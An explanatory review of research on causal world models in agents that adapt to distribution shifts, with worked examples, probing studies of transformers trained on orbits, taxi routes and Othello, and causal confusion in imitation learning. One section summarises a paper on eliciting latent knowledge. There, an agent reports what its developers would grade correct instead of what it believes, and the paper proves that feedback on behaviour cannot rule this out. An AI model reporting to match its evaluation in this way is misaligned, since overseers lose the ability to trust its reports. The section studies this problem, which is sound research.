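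Theorem 3 is the converse. Anyone with the causal model can compute an optimal policy for any soft intervention and any utility that depends on those variables, and small errors in the model lead to proportionally small regret. The result for exact models was already well known. Together, Theorems 2 and 3 imply that an approximate causal model is necessary and sufficient for robust choice under these shifts.

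Theorem 3 also implies that an agent which has learned to cope with shifts while pursuing one payoff has the information it needs to pursue any other payoff on the same variables, without new data. Richens and Everitt speculate that this might help explain how general competence can arise from training on a narrow objective.

### A bet on Y

The proof works by finding the point at which the agent switches its decision, which a small bet can illustrate. An agent bets on whether Y is 0 or 1 and earns 1 if it is right and nothing otherwise. It can't see X or Y before it bets, but it knows which intervention is in force. X is 1 half the time.

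Suppose that in world A, X causes Y. X is 1 with probability 0.5, and Y is 1 with probability 0.9 when X = 1 and 0.6 when X = 0. In world B, Y causes X. Y is 1 with probability 0.75, and X is 1 with probability 0.6 when Y = 1 and 0.2 when Y = 0. The joint distribution is the same in both worlds (for example, X and Y are both 1 in 45% of cases), so no one could tell the worlds apart from passively collected data, however much they had.

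Simple interventions don't help an observer much either. If an experimenter forces X to 1, the chance that Y = 1 is 0.9 in world A and 0.75 in world B, so an optimal agent bets on 1 in both. If the experimenter forces X to 0, the chances are 0.6 and 0.75, so the agent again bets on 1 in both. From each bet, the observer learns only that the probability that Y = 1 is above one half.

To find the number itself, the experimenter makes the bet on 1 gradually less attractive. With probability q they force X to x and let Y take its course, and with probability 1 − q they force Y to 0. Let p = P(Y=1 | do(X=x)). Under this mixture Y is 1 with probability qp, so a bet on 1 wins with probability qp and a bet on 0 with probability 1 − qp. The first is better when

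qp > 1/2, that is, when q > 1/(2p).

The agent bets on 0 when q is small and switches to 1 as q passes this value.

| World | Switch point for do(X=1) | Implied P(Y=1) | Switch point for do(X=0) | Implied P(Y=1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (X causes Y) | 0.556 | 0.9 | 0.833 | 0.6 |
| B (Y causes X) | 0.667 | 0.75 | 0.667 | 0.75 |

An observer can calculate p = 1/(2q) from where the agent switches, without seeing X or Y. The two switch points differ in world A, so X affects Y there, but they are the same in world B, so X has no effect.

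The general version has the same form. Take any intervention σ of interest, and let σ′ be a second intervention under which a different decision is best. Domain dependence guarantees that σ′ exists. Let Q be the expected utility of the decision that is best under σ′ minus that of its rival, when σ is in force, and let Δ be the same difference when σ′ is in force. Under the mixture, with weight q on σ, the difference is qQ + (1 − q)Δ, which is zero at

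q_crit = Δ / (Δ − Q).

The observer gets Δ from the utility function and q_crit from the agent's behaviour, then solves for Q. In the bet, Δ is 1 and Q is 1 − 2p, so q_crit is again 1/(2p). Richens and Everitt estimate q_crit by drawing q at random many times and counting how often the agent makes the decision that is best under σ′. With an optimal agent, an observer could find q_crit faster by repeatedly halving the interval, and ten questions would locate it to within about a thousandth.

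The recovered model is incomplete in world B. X doesn't affect the payoff there and the agent can't see X, so the agent's behaviour doesn't depend on how Y affects X. An observer who also had records of both variables could infer that Y causes X, because the two are correlated, X doesn't cause Y, and the list of variables contains no common cause. If the agent could see X before betting, X would affect the payoff through the bet, and Theorem 1 would apply to X as well.

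### Working back through a larger graph

With more variables, the observer begins with the direct causes of the utility and works backwards. Suppose world A also contains a variable W that influences X. The rule for Y is already known from the first two switch points. Now the experimenter fixes W = 1 and leaves X and Y alone. If r is the unknown probability that X = 1 in this case, then

P(Y=1 | do(W=1)) = 0.9r + 0.6(1 − r) = 0.6 + 0.3r.

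If the agent switches at q = 0.595, this probability is 0.84 and r is 0.8. Each step has only one unknown, because earlier steps have determined the rest. For variables with more than two values, Richens and Everitt use an intervention that keeps one value unchanged and maps all the others to a single alternative, which again leaves one unknown.

To find the direct causes of X, the experimenter fixes everything except X and the variables on its path to the utility, then changes one of the fixed variables. If the implied probability for X changes, that variable is a direct cause. For variables that affect the utility only through what the agent sees, the experimenter first hides all the agent's observations except the relevant one, then proceeds as before.

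Richens and Everitt illustrate the method with a doctor who prescribes pain relief to patients who may have either of two diseases. Nobody can observe the diseases directly, but treatments exist for both. If the doctor's prescriptions adapt well after each treatment, an observer could work out from the prescriptions alone how common the diseases are and whether one causes the other.

### How regret becomes error

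Real agents make mistakes, and in the betting example it is easy to calculate how far these can mislead an observer. The two bets differ in expected payoff by |2qp − 1|. An agent whose regret is at most d may choose either bet whenever this difference is no more than d, so its switch point can lie anywhere between (1 − d)/(2p) and (1 + d)/(2p). The observer's estimate, which is 1 divided by twice the switch point, must then lie between

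p/(1 + d) and p/(1 − d).

For small d the error is at most about p·d, so halving the regret halves the error.

| Regret d | Estimates possible in world A, do(X=1) | Estimates possible in world A, do(X=0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 0.05 | 0.86 to 0.95 | 0.57 to 0.63 |
| 0.10 | 0.82 to 1.00 | 0.55 to 0.67 |
| 0.20 | 0.75 to 1.00 | 0.50 to 0.75 |

At d = 0.1 the ranges are well apart, and the observer can be sure that X affects Y. At d = 0.2 they meet at 0.75. An agent in world A could then switch at 0.667 for both values of X, as an optimal agent does in world B, and these two tests could no longer distinguish the worlds. This is why the graph in Theorem 2 lacks the weaker arrows. If the effect of X on Y were smaller, less regret would hide it.

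Errors grow along a chain of causes, so the result is less reassuring than the word "linear" may make it sound. Take the variable W again, and suppose the rule for Y is known exactly and the agent's regret is 0.05. The estimate of the 0.84 may then lie anywhere from 0.80 to 0.88. To get r, the observer subtracts 0.6 and divides by 0.3, which gives an estimate anywhere from 0.67 to 0.95. With a weaker link, the observer divides by a smaller number and the error grows more, so a long chain of weak links would require an agent with very little regret.

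Richens and Everitt tested the method on 1,000 randomly generated environments. Each had two hidden yes-or-no variables with an arrow in a random direction between them, a random joint distribution, and a random utility that depended on both variables and on a yes-or-no decision. They measured regret relative to the difference in expected utility between the two decisions before any shift. When they allowed a regret of 30% of this difference, the method still found the right direction for the arrow in about 90% of environments, compared with 50% for random guessing. The error appeared to grow more slowly than in proportion to regret.

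The setup probably accounts for some of this success. The agents in the simulation were not trained. The program calculated the best decision from the true model and, where the other decision also satisfied the regret bound, picked one of the two at random. Such random mistakes largely cancel out. In the bet with p = 0.9 and d = 0.1, an agent may choose either side for q between 0.50 and 0.61. If it chooses at random there, it will on average appear to switch in the middle, at the correct 0.556. An agent that always kept betting on 0 for as long as the bound allowed would switch at 0.61, and the observer would estimate 0.82 instead of 0.9. Trained networks tend to have systematic biases, so the worst-case calculation may describe them better than the simulation does.

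### The agent must know what changed

The agent in the theorem takes a description of the shift as an input, whereas deployed systems seldom receive notice that their data have changed. Richens and Everitt argue that the result extends to agents without a description, because adapting to an unknown shift is harder than adapting to a known one. An agent that can adapt without a description could also adapt with one by ignoring it, so the harder task requires any knowledge that the easier task does.

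This argument is correct, but it applies only to agents that cope with the shifts, and in many tasks no agent could cope without the description of the interventions. In the bet, the agent sees nothing before it chooses. If nobody told it about the interventions, it would have to make the same bet whether Y was certain to be 0 or certain to be 1, and it would have a regret of 1 in one of the two cases.

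The theorem does not conflict with the benchmark results in which models using all the features beat models restricted to causes. Those models had no information about what had changed, and each was tested on a new hospital or state rather than on every possible intervention on every variable. A model can do well on such a test without coming close to meeting the theorem's premise.

An agent that isn't told about a shift may be able to infer it. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2026), in *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs*, study an agent that already has a causal model and a set of possible shifts, and continually estimates both the state of the world and the current shift. They prove that the optimal value of a plan keeps the mathematical form that standard planning algorithms rely on, so those algorithms still apply.

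They also show that even perfect knowledge of the new distribution may not identify the shift. If a fair coin now lands heads three times in four, the shift may have turned half its tails into heads, or it may have turned all its tails into heads while turning half its heads into tails. Both shifts have the same effect on a fair coin, so the ambiguity matters only if something else about the coin also changes. A coin with two heads, for example, would always land heads after the first shift but only half the time after the second.

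### What training would have to supply

If low regret under all these shifts requires a causal model, an agent can't achieve it from data that don't determine the causal model. Richens and Everitt describe transfer as containing a hidden causal discovery problem.

Suppose an agent in world A or world B has learned from unlimited records of X and Y, which are identical in both worlds, and must now bet under mixtures of do(X=0) and do(Y=0). It should switch bets at 0.833 in world A and at 0.667 in world B. The best compromise is to switch at 0.741, which gives a maximum regret of 0.11 in either world. Any other fixed switch point does worse in one of them.

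The agent could tell the two worlds apart if it also received values of X recorded while someone was interfering with Y, because X would change in world B, where Y causes X, but not in world A. Additional assumptions about the form of the causal rules can sometimes settle the direction as well. So the theorem does not rule out learning a causal model from a fixed dataset, but the data and the learner's assumptions must together contain enough information to identify the right model.

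### Decisions that change the environment

The assumption that decisions do not affect the environment holds for classifiers and forecasters, but not for a robot that moves objects or a car whose lane changes affect the traffic around it. Richens and Everitt expected that they could drop the assumption, since it served mainly to simplify the proofs.

*Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) gives an algorithm for this harder case. Its simplest example is close to the bet above, except that the decision also influences X. (The paper defines the payoff as D AND Y, but its arithmetic is for a payoff that rewards a match between D and Y.) Ceriscioli and Mohan force X to 0, which cuts off the decision's influence on it, and mix this with do(Y=1). The agent switches at q = 5/7, which implies that Y is 0 with probability 0.5 ÷ (5/7) = 0.7. When they force X to 1 instead,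 the same procedure gives a probability of 0.1, so X must be a cause of Y.

This algorithm has stricter requirements than the original. The agent must be optimal, and the observer must know in advance which variables the decision depends on, which ones it directly affects, and what else affects those variables. It also leaves out the rules for the variables that the decision directly affects, because a switch point provides one equation, but such a variable may behave differently under each of the two decisions, which makes two unknowns. For an agent that acts on the world, these missing rules are among the most important, because they describe the immediate effects of its actions.

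The full version, *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (2025), proves that agents that adapt to distribution shifts must have learned the causal model of their environment, even when their actions affect that environment. Ceriscioli and Mohan extend the result to sequences of decisions in which the agent sees only part of the state. They also identify conditions under which one robust agent is enough to recover the whole causal model and work out the best policies for other agents in the same environment. In the earlier paper they did this by fixing each of the other agents' policies and treating its decision as one more variable.

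### What "learned" means

Richens and Everitt conclude that the agent's policy, as a function of the shift, is "informationally equivalent" to a causal model, so anyone who had the policy could calculate the model from it. This result about behaviour doesn't establish that any part of the network represents X, or that the network computes the effect of X on Y before the agent chooses.

An agent for world A could consist of just two thresholds, switching its bet at 0.556 if X is forced to 1 and at 0.833 if X is forced to 0. It would make the optimal bet in all the mixtures above, and an observer could recover 0.9 and 0.6 from its choices. By the theorem's definition, this agent has learned the relation between X and Y, even though it has no component that stands for Y or for the arrow between X and Y.

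One could object that such a list would be impossibly long for a realistic environment, so a network of limited size would have to store the causal model in some compact form and derive its decisions from that. This is plausible, and a reason to look inside robust agents for variables that match those in the world. But this argument about memory and compression is not part of the theorem. Even if it is right, it doesn't predict where in the network the variables are or how the network encodes them, so probes and interchange interventions are still necessary.

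The result has a more direct use for interpretability when the agent accepts a description of the shift as an input, because an observer can then recover its causal model by asking what it would do under shifts that never take place. Richens and Everitt hope that researchers could use this to extract understandable models from systems that control things people understand poorly, such as the plasma in a fusion reactor. This would be difficult in practice, because an observer would first need evidence that the agent's regret is low across a very large set of shifts, and would have to know which variables to ask about. If the agent's regret were high, the procedure would still produce numbers, but they might not describe the world or anything in the agent.

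### Long goals in place of shifts

A companion theorem in *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the agent is competent at many goals, and involves no shifts. The environment has finitely many states, and each action leads from one state to another with fixed probabilities. The agent sees the full state and can reach every state from every other. A goal might be to reach a certain state eventually, to complete a sequence of n such steps, or to complete either of two such sequences. The depth of the goal is n.

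Suppose that, for every goal of depth up to n, the agent succeeds with at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability. Then its choices determine an estimate of each transition probability P, the chance that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and n = 101, the bound on the error is about 0.07. An agent that reaches only a tenth of the best possible success rate allows the same accuracy if it does so on goals ten times as deep. The bound is much weaker for rare events, relative to their probability. With P = 0.001 and the same δ and n, the possible error is nearly five times P, so an agent can be competent without having learned how likely unusual outcomes are.

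To extract the probabilities, Richens and colleagues give the agent either-or goals and observe which alternative it pursues. For example, an observer might ask it to try an action 100 times and get a certain result either at most k times or more than k times. If the result has probability P, the agent would switch from one alternative to the other at a value of k close to 100P. The threshold k plays the same role as the weight q in the bet. In their experiments, the average error of the recovered model fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the depth of the goals the agents had learned to handle.

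The second theorem concerns short-sighted agents, whose goals must come true immediately after their first action. Even if such an agent is optimal, its policy places no useful bounds on the transition probabilities, because it needs to know only which action makes the goal most likely. It would choose the same action whether the two options had success probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 or of 0.2 and 0.1.

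The agent in the bet also makes a single decision with an immediate payoff, but an observer can recover exact probabilities by varying the mixture continuously to find the point at which the two options are equally good. Without shifts, the observer needs an agent that pursues long goals to recover exact probabilities. If an agent only ever chooses among a few fixed options in one unchanging environment, its choices reveal little more than how it ranks those options.

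The companion theorem recovers transition probabilities rather than a causal model. These probabilities describe what follows from each of the agent's own actions, assuming the environment's rules stay the same. They do not by themselves describe what would happen if something else changed those rules. An agent might therefore satisfy this theorem's conditions in its training environment and still fail after a distribution shift.

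### Agents that know more than they report

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) applies the same framework to honesty. The problem is how to train a capable AI system to report what it believes, including about things its developers cannot observe. Richens and Everitt are co-authors, and the paper uses their definition of an agent as a map from shifts to policies. It calls an agent "robustly capable" if its policy is optimal under every shift.

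One of their examples is a system that answers questions about the weather from instrument readings. Suppose the developers grade its answers using the same readings, which are always right during training. One possible agent reports what it believes the weather to be, and another reports whatever the developers would mark as correct. Both give the same answers and receive the same grades throughout training. Then the wind gauge jams and shows no wind on a stormy day. The first agent infers from the other instruments that it is probably windy and reports this, while the second reports no wind.

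Friedl and colleagues prove that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee the honest agent, even when that feedback is perfect throughout training. Any strategy that has no preference among robustly capable agents may instead produce one that simulates the evaluation. The theorem doesn't show that the dishonest agent is more likely, and it doesn't cover strategies that also examine an agent's internals.

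The two agents therefore do not differ in capability. Both have to know how the weather affects the instruments, because the readings determine their grades. By Richens and Everitt's theorem, an observer could in principle recover this knowledge from either agent's responses to described shifts, and then calculate the chance of wind without asking about it. But the observer would already need to have the relevant variable on their list and be able to describe interventions on it to the agent, so the method could not reveal a cause that only the agent had discovered.

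## A model of planetary orbits that had not learned gravity

Most trained networks can't take a description of a shift as an input, so an observer can't test them the way Richens and Everitt test an agent. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, used retraining instead. They trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits, retrained copies of it on small new tasks, and examined what each copy predicted where its new data didn't determine the answer. All the orbits obeyed Newton's law of gravitation, so a model that used the law should easily learn to predict the force on a planet. The transformer predicted orbits almost perfectly, but after retraining it predicted forces very badly. Researchers still disagree about whether the transformer had never learned the law or lost it during retraining.

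### Taxi routes in Manhattan

The experiment followed an earlier one with street maps. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, turned Manhattan taxi rides into sequences that gave the origin, the destination and a compass direction for each street along the way. They built the routes as shortest paths, as shortest paths after random changes to the street lengths ("noisy" paths), and as random walks, and trained transformers on each set to predict the next turn. The transformers never saw the map, which has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets.

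Nearly 100% of the predicted next turns were legal. When the model trained on shortest paths connected two places it had not seen paired in training, 97% of its routes were the shortest possible. A linear probe on the activations also identified the taxi's current intersection in more than 90% of cases.

A high rate of legal moves can be weak evidence. Suppose two players drop discs into a grid with seven columns and 1,000 rows until it is full. A program that picks a column at random, without tracking the grid, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are seldom full. A tester has to look many moves ahead to show that the program isn't tracking the grid.

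Vafa and colleagues therefore compared whole continuations. If two routes reach the same intersection and have the same destination, they should allow the same continuations, and the compression score measures how closely a model follows this rule. A second score measures whether a model distinguishes routes that end in different situations. They also forced detours by replacing the model's chosen turn with a random legal one at a set rate.

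| Training routes | Compression score (1 is perfect) | Valid routes, no detours | Detours at 1% of turns | Detours at 10% | Detours at 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.10 | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Noisy shortest paths | 0.05 | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 74% |

The random-walk model was by far the most robust, and it separated different situations almost perfectly. But at the highest detour rate, only 51% of its routes were valid when the forced turns were the ones it ranked lowest. Vafa and colleagues also drew the street map implied by its routes, which contained streets pointing in impossible directions and flyovers that do not exist. As a control, they added random errors to correct routes at the same rate as the model's and drew the map again. This map was much closer to the real one, so they concluded that the model did not simply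 have a good map and make occasional mistakes.

### What accurate prediction leaves open

In *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?*, Yuan and Liu (2026) give a small example of why more data of the same kind may not help. An object circles a fixed centre at distance 1 and speed 1. Gravity would accelerate it inwards at 1/r², where r is its distance from the centre, and a spring would accelerate it inwards at r. Both equal 1 at distance 1, so the two laws produce the same motion, and even an endless, noiseless recording of it could not show which law was at work.

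If the object is instead released from rest at distance 2, its initial acceleration is 1/4 under gravity and 2 under the spring, and after 0.4 units of time the two predicted distances differ by about 0.138. With an instrument error of standard deviation 0.1, an observer who judges from one release will pick the wrong law about a quarter of the time, and one who averages ten releases will do so less than 2% of the time. Watching the circular orbit for longer does not help the observer choose between the laws. The release is an intervention that changes the starting conditions but not the law, and it separates the two hypotheses because their predictions differ at distances the original orbit never reaches.

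The orbit transformer was trained on more varied data than a single circle. Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems with one to ten planets each, a range of orbit shapes, and stars of half to five times the sun's mass. They recorded positions every week in half of the sequences and every six months in the rest, and divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins so that the network could treat positions as tokens. The transformer had 109 million parameters and trained on 20 billion tokens. On new solar systems its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where R² is the share of the variation they account for and 1 is perfect. Its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from simply repeating the last position.

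Such varied orbits would rule out a spring, but they would not show that a network had learned a force. Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses with the sun at one focus long before Newton explained them by a force. Anyone who can fit the ellipse and its timing can predict where a planet will be next without calculating a force. The simulation worked in much the same way, solving Kepler's equation for each planet and ignoring the planets' pull on one another. A network that only fitted ellipses could therefore have scored as well as one that used Newton's law, and only a task that needed the force could distinguish them.

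### The inductive bias probe

A small dataset never determines the answers for inputs outside it, and a learner's inductive bias is its tendency to fill those gaps in one way rather than another. Vafa and colleagues test whether this tendency matches a proposed model of the world. The tester first specifies a state φ(x) for each input x, which for an orbit consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The tester then generates many small datasets D whose answers depend only on the state, and fine-tunes (continues training) a fresh copy of the network on each one. Each copy gives a prediction function m_D, and the tester compares these functions on inputs that had no labels.

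The simplest case has finitely many states and yes-or-no answers. Imagine a walker on a line of five positions, starting at position 1. The sequences "right, right" and "right, stay, right" both end at position 3. If each position receives a random label, a learner that tracks position should give the two sequences the same answer whatever the labels are. Two quantities measure this:

R-IB = P( m_D(X) = m_D(X′) | φ(X) = φ(X′) ),

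D-IB = 1 − P( m_D(X) = m_D(X′) | φ(X) ≠ φ(X′) ).

The first is high when inputs in the same state get the same answer, and the second is high when inputs in different states tend to get different answers. Both are necessary, since a network that always answered "yes" would score perfectly on the first. Vafa and colleagues rescale them so that 0 means no information about the state and 1 means a perfect score.

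For numerical answers, they measure how well the prediction for one input can be worked out from the prediction for another, across all the datasets:

Î(x, x′) = −min_h E_D[ ℓ( h(m_D(x)), m_D(x′) ) ],

where ℓ is a loss and h ranges over a chosen set of functions. They calculate the same quantity, I*, for an "oracle" that receives the true state and learns from the same datasets. The inductive bias towards the proposed model is then

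IB(a, b) = E[ Î(X, X′) | a ≤ I*(X, X′) ≤ b ].

If the network extrapolates as the oracle does, plotting IB against I* gives a 45-degree line. In the orbit test, h leaves its input unchanged and ℓ is squared error, so the plot compares the distances between pairs of the network's predictions with the distances between pairs of the oracle's.

Researchers fine-tuned 100 copies of the orbit transformer, each on 100 examples whose answers were linear functions of the state. The copies often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in similar states. This does not contradict the theorem that robust adaptation requires a causal model, because the network adapted badly.

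### The laws it appeared to follow

Predicting the force on a planet is a more concrete test. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the transformer on our solar system, giving it the true force at 1% of the points, and it predicted the force poorly at the rest. They then fine-tuned it to predict the size of the force in thousands of two-body systems. To make this easier, they included two labelled points from every test system and tested only at moments that closely resembled the training examples. Finally, they used symbolic regression to search for a short formula that fit the transformer's predictions for five random samples, which they call galaxies.

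| Sample | Formula for the force, up to a constant |
|---|---|
| True law | m₁m₂ / r² |
| Galaxy 1 | [sin(1 / sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] / (1/r + m₂) |
| Galaxy 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| Galaxy 3 | cos(sin(0.48 / m₁)) |
| Galaxy 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Galaxy 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

Three of the five formulas do not contain the distance r. With an oracle that averaged the two nearest labelled states, the same search found the correct law in all five samples, so neither the data nor the search procedure made the task impossible.

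The table supports the claim that the network's force predictions followed neither Newton's law nor any other simple law. It supports this better than it supports Vafa and colleagues' conclusion that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. All five formulas come from one fine-tuned network, tested on different random points from the same test set. When the numbers follow no short formula, a search that can use sines and cosines will return an arbitrary formula that changes with the points, so five different formulas don't mean that the network contained five laws.

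A transformer trained on pairs of bodies with similar masses also did badly, and its formula was m₁ / exp(r), so the failure did not depend on having a heavy star and tiny planets.

The group gave a smaller version of the test to three general language models of 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model was given the positions in five solar systems, along with 10 of the 450 force values for each system, and had to predict the rest. The prompt described a planet orbiting the sun but did not say that the numbers were forces. Most of the predictions were poor. The models' training data included a great deal of physics, so they probably failed to recognise that the law of gravity applied. The test was small, and newer models might do better.

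### Walkers and board games

The probe gave mixed results in simpler worlds. For the walker on a line, networks scored well with few positions and worse as the number grew. With five positions, the LSTM, an older recurrent network, scored 0.78 for respecting the state and 0.92 for distinguishing states, while the transformer scored 0.48 and 0.68. Every network's top prediction was always a legal move.

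In Othello, almost all of the networks' top moves were legal too, but every network scored lower for distinguishing states than it had on the line with five positions. Vafa and colleagues suggest that the networks group together boards that allow the same next moves. When they fine-tuned a network to draw the board, it often drew one that had some pieces wrong but allowed the same legal moves as the true board. The transformer was also more likely to give two different boards the same answer if they had the same legal moves. Grouping boards this way is reasonable for a network trained only to predict the next move.

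One result makes the probe's scores hard to interpret. A transformer with no Othello training scored about the same as the trained one for respecting the board (0.71 and 0.70) and higher for distinguishing boards (0.84 against 0.62). Yet the trained transformer had clearly learned something useful about the board, because it could identify which player had more pieces with 96% accuracy, compared with 75% for the untrained one. Across the networks, probe scores correlated with performance on such tasks, quite weakly for this task and strongly for another.

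### Whether fine-tuning erased the law

Fine-tuning changes the network it is supposed to test. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) repeated the orbit experiment and compared fine-tuning with a linear probe on the frozen network. On 50 test sets with conditions outside the training range, the probe's force predictions had a correlation of 0.91 with the true values, compared with 0.05 after full fine-tuning. A linear probe on the raw positions reached only 0.45, so some of the first probe's accuracy came from what the network had computed.

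Internò and colleagues also found that fine-tuning mainly altered the deeper layers, where information about speed and distance became harder to read while information about mass remained readable. Every example in the fine-tuning data had a star of the same mass, and they argue that such narrow data let the network discard quantities it would need elsewhere. This explanation fits the force-arrow task, which used only our solar system. It is less convincing for the force-size task, where the stars' masses varied.

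The probe's success does not show that the network used Newton's law to predict orbits. A symbolic regression on the probe's output found a 1/r² term plus a remainder that depended on distance and mass, whereas the true law multiplies the masses by 1/r². A network that tracks an ellipse accurately will also contain much of the information needed to work out the force, even if it never computes it. Fine-tuning can also lead researchers to overestimate what a network had already learned. In a supernova simulation that the original network predicted badly, Internò and colleagues found that full fine-tuning cut the error in estimating energy from 140% to 18%, evidently because the network learned the task during the test.

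The taxi experiment has drawn a similar reply with stronger evidence. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) found an accurate street map inside the random-walk model. They could read nearly every intersection from its activations. They also edited the taxi's encoded position to place it next to the goal. For 99% of the intersections they could test, the model's next move then reached the goal from the new position in at least one ride, which is evidence that the model uses the encoded position. When they inserted an intersection and a legal turn, the correct next intersection was activated most strongly for 77% of streets.

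They trace the illegal turns to the model losing track of its position on this map. The model stores thousands of intersections as overlapping directions in its activations, and when the signal for the current position weakens, the signal for a wrong intersection can override it. The correct signal is weakest when a taxi has made at least 60 moves and is still at least 20 from its destination. Only 0.1% of positions in training were like this, compared with 5.4% in the test used to reconstruct the map. Forced detours also lead to such positions. Strengthening the correct signal or removing the interference made illegal turns much less likely.

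The compression score has the same weakness as a test of the map. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes. The model had placed both routes at the correct intersection in every pair, yet 94 pairs failed the test. Moving the goal further away lowered the score from 0.98 to 0.17, although the model still located the taxi correctly. The earlier control scattered errors at random, so it could not reproduce mistakes that cluster on long rides. But this analysis covers only the best of the three kinds of taxi model, and it doesn't explain why the models trained on shortest paths broke down when only one turn in a hundred was a detour.

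### Training choices that make forces appear

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) changed how the orbit network learned, starting with the 7,000 bins. Each bin's embedding, a list of numbers, starts out random, so the network has to learn from data that neighbouring bins are neighbouring places. In the original network, a linear probe on these embeddings recovered the coordinates with an R² of only 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds. Gravity depends on distance, so Liu and colleagues regard this distortion as a serious obstacle. Later layers may have corrected some of it, since Internò and colleagues could read forces from them.

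Using fewer bins improved the map, and continuous coordinates removed the need to learn one. Vafa and colleagues had tried continuous coordinates and found that they worked less well than bins. Liu and colleagues attribute this to small errors that build up until the predicted planet falls into the sun or flies away. When they added noise to the past positions during training, the network learned to tolerate such errors and outperformed the version with bins.

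Even so, the improved network fitted ellipses. With the last 100 positions available, probes recovered the dimensions and orientation of the ellipse with an R² of about 0.998 and the force with about 0.9. When the network could see only the last two positions, the pattern reversed, with about 0.999 for the force and 0.9 for the ellipse. The equation of motion explains why. For a short time step Δt,

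r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a·Δt².

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line at constant speed, and the acceleration a bends the path. Two positions are too few to fit an ellipse directly, so the network has to calculate the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass.

This result also weakens the case that the original network had learned Newton's law. Probing an ellipse-fitting network gave an R² of about 0.9 for the force, and the correlation of 0.91 that Internò and colleagues report corresponds to an R² of about 0.83. The two experiments differ in their data and networks, but a probe result of that size is compatible with a network that has learned Newton's law or one that fits ellipses.

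Liu and colleagues used an easier setup than the original study. Their sun always had the same mass, so the acceleration depended only on the planet's position, and they used a single time step. They also chose the two-position window because they already knew that Newton's equation needs only two positions. A researcher looking for an unknown law would not know this, and choosing the window by prediction error would mislead them, because the networks with longer windows predicted orbits more accurately.

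Other groups have built in different assumptions. *Where Structure Enters a World Model* (2026) repeats the force-arrow test with positions measured relative to other bodies and an extra training objective for change over time. Average agreement with the true direction rose from 0.34 to 0.54, where 1 is perfect, across 16 combinations of orbit and time step. *Foundation Models for Astrophysics* (2026) contrasts the generic transformer with networks that represent bodies and the forces between pairs of them. Researchers can recover the law from these networks, but the designers supplied much of the answer by assuming that pairwise forces exist.

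In *From Observation to Insight*, Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026) take the orbit result as evidence that better interpretation tools are not enough, because a network trained only to predict may contain no mechanism to find. They want training itself to favour reusable mechanisms. The experiments with two-position windows support their view that training choices matter, but the Manhattan map shows that ordinary next-step prediction can sometimes produce an accurate model of the world that a behavioural test fails to detect.

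Liu and colleagues speculate that a network which calculates forces would predict unfamiliar motion better. A sudden push to a planet halfway through its orbit would be a good test. A network that calculates forces could predict the planet's next position from two positions recorded after the push, whereas one that fits an ellipse to the last 100 positions would be combining points from two orbits.

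## Agents that pursue a correlate of the goal

The orbit transformer predicted the planets' motion but had no effect on it. An agent that drives a car or plays a game partly determines what it sees next, so its own mistakes can cause a distribution shift. If two variables almost always went together in its training data, a shift that separates them will show which one the agent was following. Between 2019 and 2023, researchers demonstrated this with small agents in simulators and video games, and examined one agent's activations. Those agents are now mainly of historical interest, but researchers still disagree about whether larger models and more data solve the problem.

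### The brake light

Behaviour cloning trains a network to copy an expert by predicting the expert's actions from what the expert saw at each moment. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a thought experiment in which two identical networks learn to drive this way. One sees the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on when the driver brakes. The other sees the same images with the dashboard masked, so it has to use the road. The first network can reach a low training error by braking whenever the light is on, in which case it will drive badly.

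The wrong rule can score well on recorded driving. Suppose a pedestrian is in view for 20 consecutive frames out of every 100, the expert brakes in exactly those frames, and the light shows whether the brake was on one frame earlier. A network that follows the light will disagree with the expert only in the first frame with the pedestrian and the first frame without, so it is right 98% of the time, even on recordings it wasn't trained on. But when this network drives, it never brakes, because the light is off at the start and stays off unless the network brakes.

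The expert's braking causes the light to come on, but the network brakes because the light is on. The distribution shifts because the network now controls the brake instead of the expert, while pedestrians still appear as before and the light still follows the brake. De Haan and colleagues call this failure causal misidentification, and most later researchers call it causal confusion.

In Nastl and Hardt's benchmarks, by contrast, adding effects of the target as inputs improved accuracy in new domains. But those models predicted things like diabetes, and their predictions did not affect inputs such as blood pressure. In the driving case, the network's own output sets the light, so the light stops carrying any information about the road.

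De Haan and colleagues produced this failure by adding the previous action to the inputs of five control tasks, including a simulated hopping robot and the Atari game Pong. Networks with this extra information needed many more demonstrations to reach the same reward, or never reached it. In Pong, a small number on the screen showed the last move, and the network trained with the number predicted the expert's moves better on held-out recordings but played worse.

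They also reproduce results from a driving experiment by Wang and colleagues in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. One network saw only an overhead view, and the other also received the car's recent positions.

| Input | Error on held-out recordings | Distance | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| View and recent positions | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 | 6.49 |
| View only | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 | 3.38 |

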